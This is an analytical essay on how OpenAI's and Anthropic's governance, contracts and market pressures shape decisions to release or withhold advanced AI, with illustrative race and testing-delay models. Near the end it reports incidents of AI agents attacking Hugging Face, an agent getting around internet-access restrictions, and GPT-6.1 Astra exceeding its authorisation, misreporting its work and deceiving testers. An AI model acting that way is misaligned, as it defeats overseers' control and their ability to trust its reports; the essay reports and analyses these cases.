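Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Going public reduced investors' formal influence, because preferred shareholders lost the board seat that they alone had filled, while the trust kept its four seats.

Investors without votes can still put pressure on the company. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO* (2026) expects the demand for profits to test its commitment to the mission. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, almost all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Suppliers will expect payment even if the trust has concerns about the next model. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

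Anthropic looks able to afford a delay of a few months. At the end of September, before the offering brought in more, it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough by itself to cover almost two years of payments at that rate. An indefinite refusal to sell its best models would be harder to afford, because the company signed those contracts expecting growth.

### A model worth $20 billion a year

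Suppose each company has finished a model that would bring in $20 billion a year, which is almost 30% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. Tests suggest the model might help attackers disable power grids, but the results are ambiguous.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | The chief executive or someone designated in his place, after advice from an internal safety group | Management, under the board |
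| Who else can stop the release | The Foundation's safety committee, or the company's board | The board |
| What the directors must weigh | Only the mission | Shareholders' returns, the people affected and the mission |
| Who can remove the directors | The Foundation, and possibly other shareholders | The trust for its four; shareholders, led by the founders, for the other three |
| Who can go to court | The attorneys general of California and Delaware; large shareholders | Shareholders with at least $2 million in shares |

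OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures both give strong protection to a careful chief executive who wants to withhold the model, even if investors are furious. OpenAI's investors can't choose new directors, and its directors aren't allowed to consider investors' losses when they decide a safety question. At Anthropic, public shareholders together have less than half of the general votes. A shareholder with $2 million in shares could sue, but would have to show that the board had a conflict of interest, was uninformed or acted irrationally. The warning in the prospectus would also make it harder for shareholders to claim that they hadn't expected such a decision.

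Legal commitments to a mission are weaker when the chief executive wants to sell and the people responsible for protecting the mission object. OpenAI's safety committee can order the company to stop. If Sam Altman, the chief executive, refused, the OpenAI Foundation could replace the company's directors, who could dismiss him, and the attorney general of California or Delaware could go to court. The committee is vulnerable because the Foundation's board chooses its members. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires the company to notify the state before materially changing the committee's authority, but not before changing its membership.

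At Anthropic the trustees can't block the model's release themselves. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, or replace them. Those four could then outvote the other three, order management to withhold the model, and dismiss Amodei if he ignored them. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires management to defer to the board on such a release, so the trustees might first have to find out that one was planned. The founders could respond by asking employees to help them overrule the trust.

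Anthropic was never a charity, so no public official has a role there like the one the attorneys general have at OpenAI. The lawyers who designed Anthropic's trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, could enforce the trust agreement. A town that lost its electricity could sue over the damage but could not have sued the trustees beforehand for neglecting their purpose.

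If each company's leaders all wanted to release the model, a court would probably defer to Anthropic's board. At OpenAI, an attorney general would have to prove that directors had let money influence a safety decision, with little public evidence of what they discussed. Others would have even less chance of winning in court. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued the company and lost before a federal jury in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Internal controls would therefore do very little to stop the release, and the public would have to rely on outside regulators.

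The people who would decide whether to withhold the model have very different amounts to lose. Each of Anthropic's co-founders held shares worth about $23 billion at the close of the first day's trading, according to Bond's *Critics are worried about Anthropic's influence after first day of public trading* (2026), though they have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. If withholding the model cut the share price by a tenth, each co-founder would lose $2.3 billion on paper, while the trustees would lose nothing.

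Amodei pledged at the listing to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz is less hopeful, because he reads the prospectus as saying that the whole industry should slow down, not Anthropic alone. If a rival were about to sell a similar model, Amodei's pledge would still commit Anthropic to wait until it was confident in its systems' safety, while the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, would not have the company slow down alone. Anthropic's directors could legally follow either course.

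### Lessons from foundation-owned companies

Some large companies have had a similar arrangement for decades. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, with about 28% of the shares and about 77% of the votes. Its shareholding is close in size to the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. Economists call such owners industrial foundations, and Denmark has an unusually large number of them.

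*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and colleagues, found that Danish companies with foundation owners borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a mission-driven owner will ruin the business. Some of the difference may come from selection, since founders tend to leave a foundation a company that is already doing well. The study also measured finances and survival, which are little evidence of the risks a company imposes on outsiders.

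Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, who proposed the contract-failure theory of nonprofits, found that foundation-owned companies did better financially when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. Their explanation is that a more distant board can judge the company more objectively. If the same holds for safety, two separate directors at the OpenAI Foundation look like a modest start.

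Foundations do sometimes use their power, though not always in the way a mission's supporters would hope. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, the Novo Nordisk Foundation demanded a bigger change of directors than the company's board would accept. The chairman and six other directors announced they would leave, and the foundation's chairman took over as the company's chairman. The foundation wanted the company to compete harder. It depends on Novo's profits, as the OpenAI Foundation may one day depend on OpenAI's.

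Guardians with no financial stake, like Anthropic's trustees, have the opposite problem. According to Fortune, the legal scholar Jesse Fried and his co-authors call it the "Ben & Jerry's risk", meaning that guardians may hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Unilever responded by selling the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling ice cream in the territories.

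An AI company's guardians could lose control in much the same way. If they block a release, the people who built the model can take their knowledge to a competitor with fewer restrictions, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023.

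## Selling weaker systems and reserving the most capable ones

OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal structures leave each release to the judgement of whoever is in charge at the time. A developer could instead set a capability threshold in advance, selling the systems below it and not those above it. Sales of the weaker systems would pay for the research, so the developer would never have to sell the most capable ones.

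Sam Altman proposed something like this before OpenAI existed. In October 2015 he suggested to Elon Musk a "Safety Board" that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), a list of court exhibits. A month later he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. These restrictions depended on how dangerous a system was, but by 2019 OpenAI had tied its restrictions to AGI instead.

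Money was the main reason to sell anything. The Verge reports that in January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned that building a product from scratch would "steal focus" from research and that investors might exert too much pressure. Licensing avoided much of this distraction because Microsoft already had products and customers. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Kahn that the company had "the option but not the obligation" to license any technology, and would refuse if a licence went against its mission.

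The arrangement also suited investors as long as AGI seemed far away. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* suggests that giving up rights to AGI was probably an easy concession in 2019. But the plan works only if the weaker systems earn enough. Each new product brings a developer closer to any limit set at a fixed level of ability. Once rivals sell systems above that limit, a developer that stays below it will struggle to keep its customers.

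### The AGI clause from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the line into their contract and then changed the terms three times.

| Terms | Who decided whether AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would lose at AGI | OpenAI's incentive | Microsoft's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Rights to the AGI system | Declare AGI to keep the system, or wait to keep its funder | Delay |
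| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, using a profit test | Rights to the AGI system, though one source disputed this | Show that its systems could earn about $100 billion | Hold OpenAI to the profit test |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | Exclusive rights, a share of revenue and access to research methods | Declare AGI early | Delay |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing | None | None |

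OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft became public only during Musk's lawsuit. It used almost the same definition of AGI as OpenAI's Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). VentureBeat reported in 2023 that, according to OpenAI, its six-member nonprofit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier technology but would have none to the AGI system.

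The board was a sensible choice of judge on paper, since its duty was to the mission and OpenAI had advised investors in its 2018 terms to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But the board also had reason to hesitate, because a declaration would take the most valuable system away from the company paying for the next one. Altman told Musk in October 2020 that OpenAI couldn't compete with Google's DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft still seemed the best source. By then OpenAI had given Microsoft a copy of GPT-3 to use in Microsoft's own products.

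The 2023 agreement reportedly added the test of about $100 billion in profits for early investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an addition to the older definition, so a system would have to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to earn that much. In December 2024, when this was reported, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

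Court documents later showed that in early 2023 Microsoft was aiming for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). California Insider adds that the target would be adjusted for inflation and would also rise by 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Four such increases would bring it to about $191 billion before inflation. No document made public so far links the $92 billion to the $100 billion threshold, but the threshold was reportedly the total due to early investors, including Microsoft. If so, Microsoft stood to lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to cover most of what Microsoft was owed.

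This reversed the clause's purpose. OpenAI could withhold its best systems from commercial use only by showing that selling them would be enormously profitable. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at office work would have stayed within Microsoft's licence.

It was unclear whether OpenAI had reserved AGI at all. OpenAI said publicly that its deal with Microsoft excluded AGI, but The Decoder reports that a source told The Information that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. The Decoder also reports that Microsoft had been barred from pursuing AGI on its own until 2030. If the deal did exclude AGI, a declaration before then that OpenAI had reached it could have left Microsoft with neither OpenAI's AGI nor the right to build its own.

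In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In the announcement, OpenAI (2025) did not say who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but it had no stated power to act if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it.

More importantly, Microsoft's licence to models and products would now run through 2032 and include "models post-AGI, with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI had therefore given up the reservation six months before the clause disappeared. The terms that still depended on AGI were mostly commercial. After a verified declaration of AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, its access to confidential research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, which Reuters puts at about 20%. If OpenAI had $50 billion in annual revenue,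 it would eventually save about $10 billion a year.

The two chief executives' public remarks matched these interests. Late in 2025, Altman said on a podcast that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Earlier that year, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test was the world economy growing by 10%. Both may have been sincere, but under the October terms, Altman's standard would have ended the payments to Microsoft, while Nadella's would have continued them for years.

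In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, published by OpenAI (2026), that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On the same day OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest up to $50 billion. GeekWire found in the filings that Amazon would have to pay $35 billion of this within five business days of a milestone whose description was redacted. Some reporters speculated that the milestone was AGI. Altman said OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", but that doesn't quite rule out a payment triggered by AGI.

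The clause ended on April 27, 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence was now non-exclusive and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Field (2026), in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, reached the same conclusion as Willison. Neither company now gains or loses money under the licence when somebody decides that AGI has arrived, so they have less reason to argue about what counts as AGI. But the contract also no longer withholds any level of capability from Microsoft.

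### Why the two companies could not fix the line

Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which insurers sell to investors, who lose money if a named disaster happens. Vague terms led to bitter disputes, including a five-year legal fight over what a bond covered after a 2008 hurricane. Newer bonds often depend on something easy to observe, such as wind speed at a particular place. Similarly, drug companies that buy an experimental treatment agree to pay the seller more if the US Food and Drug Administration approves it by a set date.

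These triggers work because neither party controls them and an outsider measures them. But OpenAI would build the system, know the most about it and decide when to make the declaration. It could also influence the result by choosing which abilities to develop or which tests to publish. An independent panel helps reduce this conflict of interest, but its experts would still need a clear question to answer.

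The Charter's definition leaves open which people a system must outperform, how to value jobs, and whether a system counts if law or caution keeps it out of those jobs. Reuters also asks whether anyone could measure the system's performance without putting it to work. If not, the developer might have to deploy a system widely before learning that it belonged in the reserve.

A limit on computing power would be easier to enforce than a line drawn at AGI, because two companies can measure computing power much more easily than they can agree on whether AGI has been reached. The October 2025 agreement included such a limit for any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI before a declaration. But a developer can make a more dangerous model with the same amount of computing power, so the limit could miss some increases in danger.

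Gradual progress makes the problem worse. If each model is only slightly better than the last, the last system sold and the first one reserved will be almost alike, and staff will be able to argue that the new one is just another upgrade. The developer will also have spent heavily on training it, so a line that was easy to agree on well in advance will be expensive to respect.

### Lines based on danger, autonomy or customers

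The companies still use Altman's original idea of a line based on danger, in the form of capability thresholds. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

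These thresholds suit the purpose better than AGI did because they concern harm directly and testers can look for some of the abilities before release. However, they set conditions for selling a model rather than reserving it permanently. OpenAI also writes the thresholds and judges the results, and in 2025 it allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Crossing a threshold doesn't end anyone's licence, but delays and restrictions still cost the developer money, so it has a financial reason to find that the model is below the threshold or that the safeguards are good enough.

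On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity under the framework. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access, and ChatGPT subscribers and programming customers were to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to widen access and loosen some restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

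OpenAI was thus selling most of a model's functions while reserving the rest. This preserves far more revenue than withholding the model would. But the model still has the dangerous ability, so the restriction works only as long as users can't get around the safeguards.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it limited access to about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix security flaws before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and planned to charge after that. It didn't intend to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but it wanted to sell models of similar ability once it had better safeguards.

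Selling to a restricted group gives defenders time to prepare, which is a benefit if other developers will soon have similar models. It also lets the developer choose who gets the advantage, and the launch partners were mostly large companies. Each new customer brings in revenue, so the developer will have a reason to widen the group. Both companies presented their restrictions as temporary, whereas the original AGI clause had permanently barred Microsoft from the most capable systems.

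Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, would let companies sell AI tools but stop them from building systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at least until people know how to control them. In his 2025 essay Keep the Future Human, tools can be strong in some of these respects but not all three. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot can answer questions on almost anything while leaving decisions to its user.

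To enforce this, he proposes that governments cap the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations and to run it at 10²⁰ operations per second. The training cap is a thousand times the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for everyone outside their international consortium. He would also make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems liable for harm even if they had not been careless.

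Customers would notice the difference between systems on either side of Aguirre's line. He argues that tools make workers more productive, while AGI could replace them "one-for-one". Wages make up a large part of a world economy of about $100 trillion, so capturing even a fraction of them would bring in trillions of dollars a year. On his account, the most valuable market lies just above the line, and a developer that stopped at the line would give up the main thing its investors hope to own.

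Aguirre attributes this reasoning to the AI companies themselves. He says they expect that individuals won't pay thousands of dollars a year for productivity tools, but that an employer will pay that much to replace a worker. This expectation probably underestimates what tools can earn, because employers buy tools too. Anthropic already earns tens of billions of dollars a year, and staff at many of its business customers presumably still direct and check the models' work. The line between a tool and a worker is also unclear. In January a programmer might approve every change an AI agent makes, and in June only the final result. The model could be the same in both months, so a rule about autonomy would have to cover how customers use a system as well as what its developer sells.

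Aguirre doesn't want a mission-driven body to hold the systems above the line either, because he believes no human institution, whether it served shareholders or humanity, could reliably control superintelligence. Reserving those systems is useful only if he is wrong, since somebody has to control them.

### When a reserved system builds products for sale

Suppose a developer finishes a system that it has promised never to sell. It keeps the weights secure and gives customers no access. Inside the company, the system writes software, invents training methods and produces training examples for a smaller model. The developer then sells the smaller model, which is below the capability limit for sale and passes all the usual tests.

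The developer has kept its promise about access rights, but the reserved system now earns money through everything it helps to make. Managers will want to use it more whenever a product is late, and they may give it wider permissions inside the company. If the smaller model learns enough from it, some of the reserved abilities will reach the market anyway.

The AGI clause dealt with this badly. Under the 2019 terms, Microsoft had no right to an AGI system, but OpenAI never said publicly that the clause barred it from licensing weaker products made with AGI's help. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft had rights even to some models that OpenAI didn't release. OpenAI listed models "intended for internal deployment or research only" among the research Microsoft could use until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever came first. The April 2026 announcement doesn't say what happened to those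 research rights.

A threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level does better, because it requires safeguards during development as well as at release. If governments could enforce it, Aguirre's cap would prevent the problem by stopping the developer from training the system. Restricting which customers get access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, doesn't by itself limit what the developer does with its own model.

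Keeping its best system in reserve could also give a developer more power than selling it would. Selling the system shares the advantage with customers, including some of the developer's competitors. A developer that kept it could use it to enter its customers' markets, and Keep the Future Human points out that general AI would let a company try this in every sector at once.

A serious reserve would therefore have to cover use as well as sale. The developer might need the same "second key" to use the system to develop a product as to release it, and outside inspectors might check the records. The reserve could also limit the system to safety research, but that limit would be hard to enforce because methods that keep a model within its instructions also make it a better product.

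## Does selling AI lead to release before safety is established?

Critics of selling advanced AI expect sellers to test too little, because delay costs a seller money while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. But a disaster could also ruin the seller, which gives it some reason to wait.

### How long a developer would test

A simple model shows how these costs interact. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration and are not estimates of real risks.

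Suppose a developer has finished an AI system that would cause a serious accident with probability *p₀* if it went on sale today. Testing finds and fixes faults, so after *t* months the probability is *p₀*·e^(−*kt*), where *k* measures how quickly testing works. Each month of delay costs the developer *R*, and an accident would cost it *V*. Its expected cost is:

*R*·*t* + *V*·*p₀*·e^(−*kt*)

More testing is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected cost of an accident by more than the delay costs. The developer does best to stop when the two are equal:

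best delay = ln(*k*·*p₀*·*V*/*R*)/*k*

If *k*·*p₀*·*V* is less than *R*, even the first day of testing costs more than it saves, so the developer releases the system at once.

Let *p₀* be 2% and *k* be 0.5, so that a month of testing removes about 39% of the remaining risk. An accident would cost the company $1,000 billion, roughly everything it is worth, and society as a whole $20,000 billion. Society also loses more from each month of delay than a seller without a close rival does, because customers have to wait for a useful product.

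| Who decides | Cost of an accident (*V*) | Cost of a month's delay (*R*) | Best delay | Chance of an accident at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller without a close rival | $1,000 billion | $5 billion | 1.4 months | 1% |
| Seller with a close rival | $1,000 billion | $10 billion | None | 2% |
| Mission-driven body without a close rival | $20,000 billion | $5 billion | 7.4 months | 0.05% |
| Mission-driven body with a close rival | $20,000 billion | $10 billion | 6.0 months | 0.1% |
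| Society as a whole | $20,000 billion | $10 billion | 6.0 months | 0.1% |

A mission changes *V* because directors with a duty to humanity must count harm to strangers as a loss. It doesn't change *R*, because a charity pays the same computing bills as a company and its rivals advance just as fast while it waits. A rival that doubles *R* shortens the best delay by 1.4 months in both cases, which eliminates the seller's whole testing period but less than a fifth of the mission-driven body's.

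The mission-driven body must still be able to afford the delay. With $20 billion left and losses of $5 billion a month, it would run out of money after four months, however much it cared about strangers. Without a close rival, it could also wait longer than is best for society, because it ignores what customers lose by waiting.

Courts could make the seller want to test for as long as the mission-driven body by holding it liable for all the harm it caused, which would raise its *V* to $20,000 billion. But a company worth $1,000 billion can't pay $20,000 billion, so liability works badly for the worst accidents. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers charged more for hurried launches, but in the 1950s insurers refused to cover the worst reactor accidents.

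Dario Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but he does not think liability alone would be enough. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Under this standard, a developer that tested for as long as its competitors might avoid liability even if the whole industry tested too little.

The gap between the delay a seller would choose and the delay society would want widens when testing works slowly. If *k* were 0.1, the seller without a close rival would release at once, while society would want a delay of almost 14 months. Testing probably works slowly on dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

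### A race without customers

The best-known model of an AI race does not include sales. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is called enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

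The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s*·*e*, so the team gains *ε*·*s*·*e*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely for nothing, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

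*s* = *μ*/(*e*·*n*), or complete safety if *μ* is at least *e*·*n*

When *μ* is 1, the formulas for the three cases that Armstrong and colleagues studied give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
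| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. A higher *μ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more and teams gain less by skimping on precautions. Surprisingly, information is dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak will take risks to make up for it. If every team's capability is public, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, and its safety level *s* equals the capability gap between the top two teams divided by the level of enmity *e*.

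That last case most resembles today's industry, where companies publish test scores and can try one another's products. The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so the leader in this model would have little room for safety.

The teams in the model sell nothing, so they could be charities or governments as easily as companies. Profit is one possible source of enmity between teams, but a charity would also feel enmity towards a rival it expected to misuse AGI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to developers that promise in advance to share very large profits. A team has less to lose from coming second if it will receive part of the winner's profits.

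Armstrong and colleagues also leave out revenue, regulators and customers who might punish carelessness, and the teams in their model choose only once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes some of these features in a model of a race over many rounds. Developers that skip precautions save money, but in each round they may be found out and earn nothing because nobody adopts their product. The more likely they are to be caught, the less they gain from skipping precautions, so in this model a market can make the race safer, but only by penalizing carelessness that somebody exposes.

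*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the effect of rivalry. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and players also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone didn't explain their choices. Players have far less at stake than the head of an AI company, but the result suggests that a cautious person may behave differently after losing the lead.

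### Hurried launches and a weakened promise

In late 2022, Microsoft ran a test in India of a version of Bing that used an early form of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies had a joint safety board to approve such uses, but it had not approved this one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the test to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied his account but later confirmed that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

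Nobody has linked the Indian test to serious harm, but it is a clear example of a company bypassing a safety check while trying to improve its product.

OpenAI hurried too, even though its nonprofit board was still in control. According to The Washington Post, it gave its staff about a week to test GPT-4o for the most serious dangers before the launch in May 2024, and planned the launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It later rated the model as no more than a medium risk, so it apparently had not released a very dangerous system, but such short tests would be a poor way to catch one.

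Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team working on how to control AI much more capable than people, resigned that same week. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and said that his team had struggled to get computing power. His account is strong evidence about OpenAI's priorities, since he had seen them from the inside and gave up a senior job, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released any particular model too early.

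Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer lowering its own standard. In its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause development if its models became more capable than it could make safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts how version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise in February 2026 with published safety goals against which the company would grade itself. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

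Anthropic also raised $30 billion that month, at a valuation of $380 billion. Tech Trenches points out the timing but doesn't claim that one caused the other. Kaplan's reason, that less careful developers might take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone, is serious and enough to explain the change. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause while rivals were pressing ahead, which is when the promise mattered most.

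### What the delays of 2026 cost

Developers have also held models back. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from wide release between February and June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI paused some training and slowed other development work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The main pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It paused training of its most capable models again in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. The pauses delayed future models but did not take existing ones off the market. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers on September 3, between the two pauses.

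OpenAI then cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation or for telling users clearly what it had done, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Tests also found more deceptive behaviour than in GPT-6 Astra.

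OpenAI's announcement that it was abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra came at an awkward time, the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* calls the decision a rare case of a large developer abandoning a release over safety. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

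The decision is good evidence that a seller can withhold a nearly finished product. However, OpenAI also had commercial reasons to withhold it, since an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work is a bad product, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A harder test would be whether a seller would withhold a model that worked perfectly for customers and endangered only other people.

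In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its next model over safety concerns. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

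Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Moving skilled people away from making models more capable is a sacrifice, and it is harder to reverse than a change of release date.

Tech Trenches is sceptical of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see training begin. The prospectus filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the weights from theft. Anthropic also kept releasing new models to customers, with Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the share sale.

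Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The criticism shows how little an outsider can learn from a voluntary delay, but it is weaker evidence of bad faith, since a developer has good reason to work on security before training a model worth stealing.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Amodei listed costly choices Anthropic had made, including the Mythos delay and a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Nathan Calvin, a critic, had listed other choices, including dropping its promise to pause and spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Both lists can be accurate, since a company may accept a delay of several months and still refuse to commit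 to a longer one.

### Whether sales or rivals cause the hurry

Losing sales and falling behind rivals are both reasons not to delay a release, so they are easy to confuse. But if developers mainly wanted to be first, a ban on selling would remove only some of the pressure to release early.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the causes with a model in which three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. A laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but none of them earns anything from current sales.

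A laboratory in this model will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative danger by at least:

*N*·*r* + *κ*·(*N* − 1)·*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. *κ* measures how much arriving early helps to win the prize, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. With Gan's values (*N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5), the impatience term is 0.75% and the prize term is 7.5%, so the threshold is about 8.3%. If one rule set the same pace for all three laboratories, none could gain on the others and the threshold would be just *r*, or 0.25%.

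| Arrangement | Time to AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 69 months | 6% |

Time is measured from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. Most of the improvement comes from removing the reward for speed. The rest comes from solving a problem that separate developers would have even if they sold nothing, which is that each considers only the part of the danger it creates that falls on itself.

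However, Gan didn't measure the strength of the prize. He chose *κ* so that the racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, which largely guarantees that the prize looks important. The 75% risk comes from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan assumes 25% instead, the prize explains an average of 44% of the difference between racing and a common rule, and the shared danger explains slightly more.

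Developers in the model race for a commercial prize, but a real developer might race for scientific fame, military power or the chance to shape AGI before somebody worse does. Sam Altman wanted to beat Google in 2015, when OpenAI had nothing to sell. Kaplan cited competitors rather than customers when he explained Anthropic's weaker promise. The Bing test and the GPT-4o launch are stronger evidence against selling AI, since both involved a product and a deadline, though a wish to get ahead of Google's products may have mattered in both.

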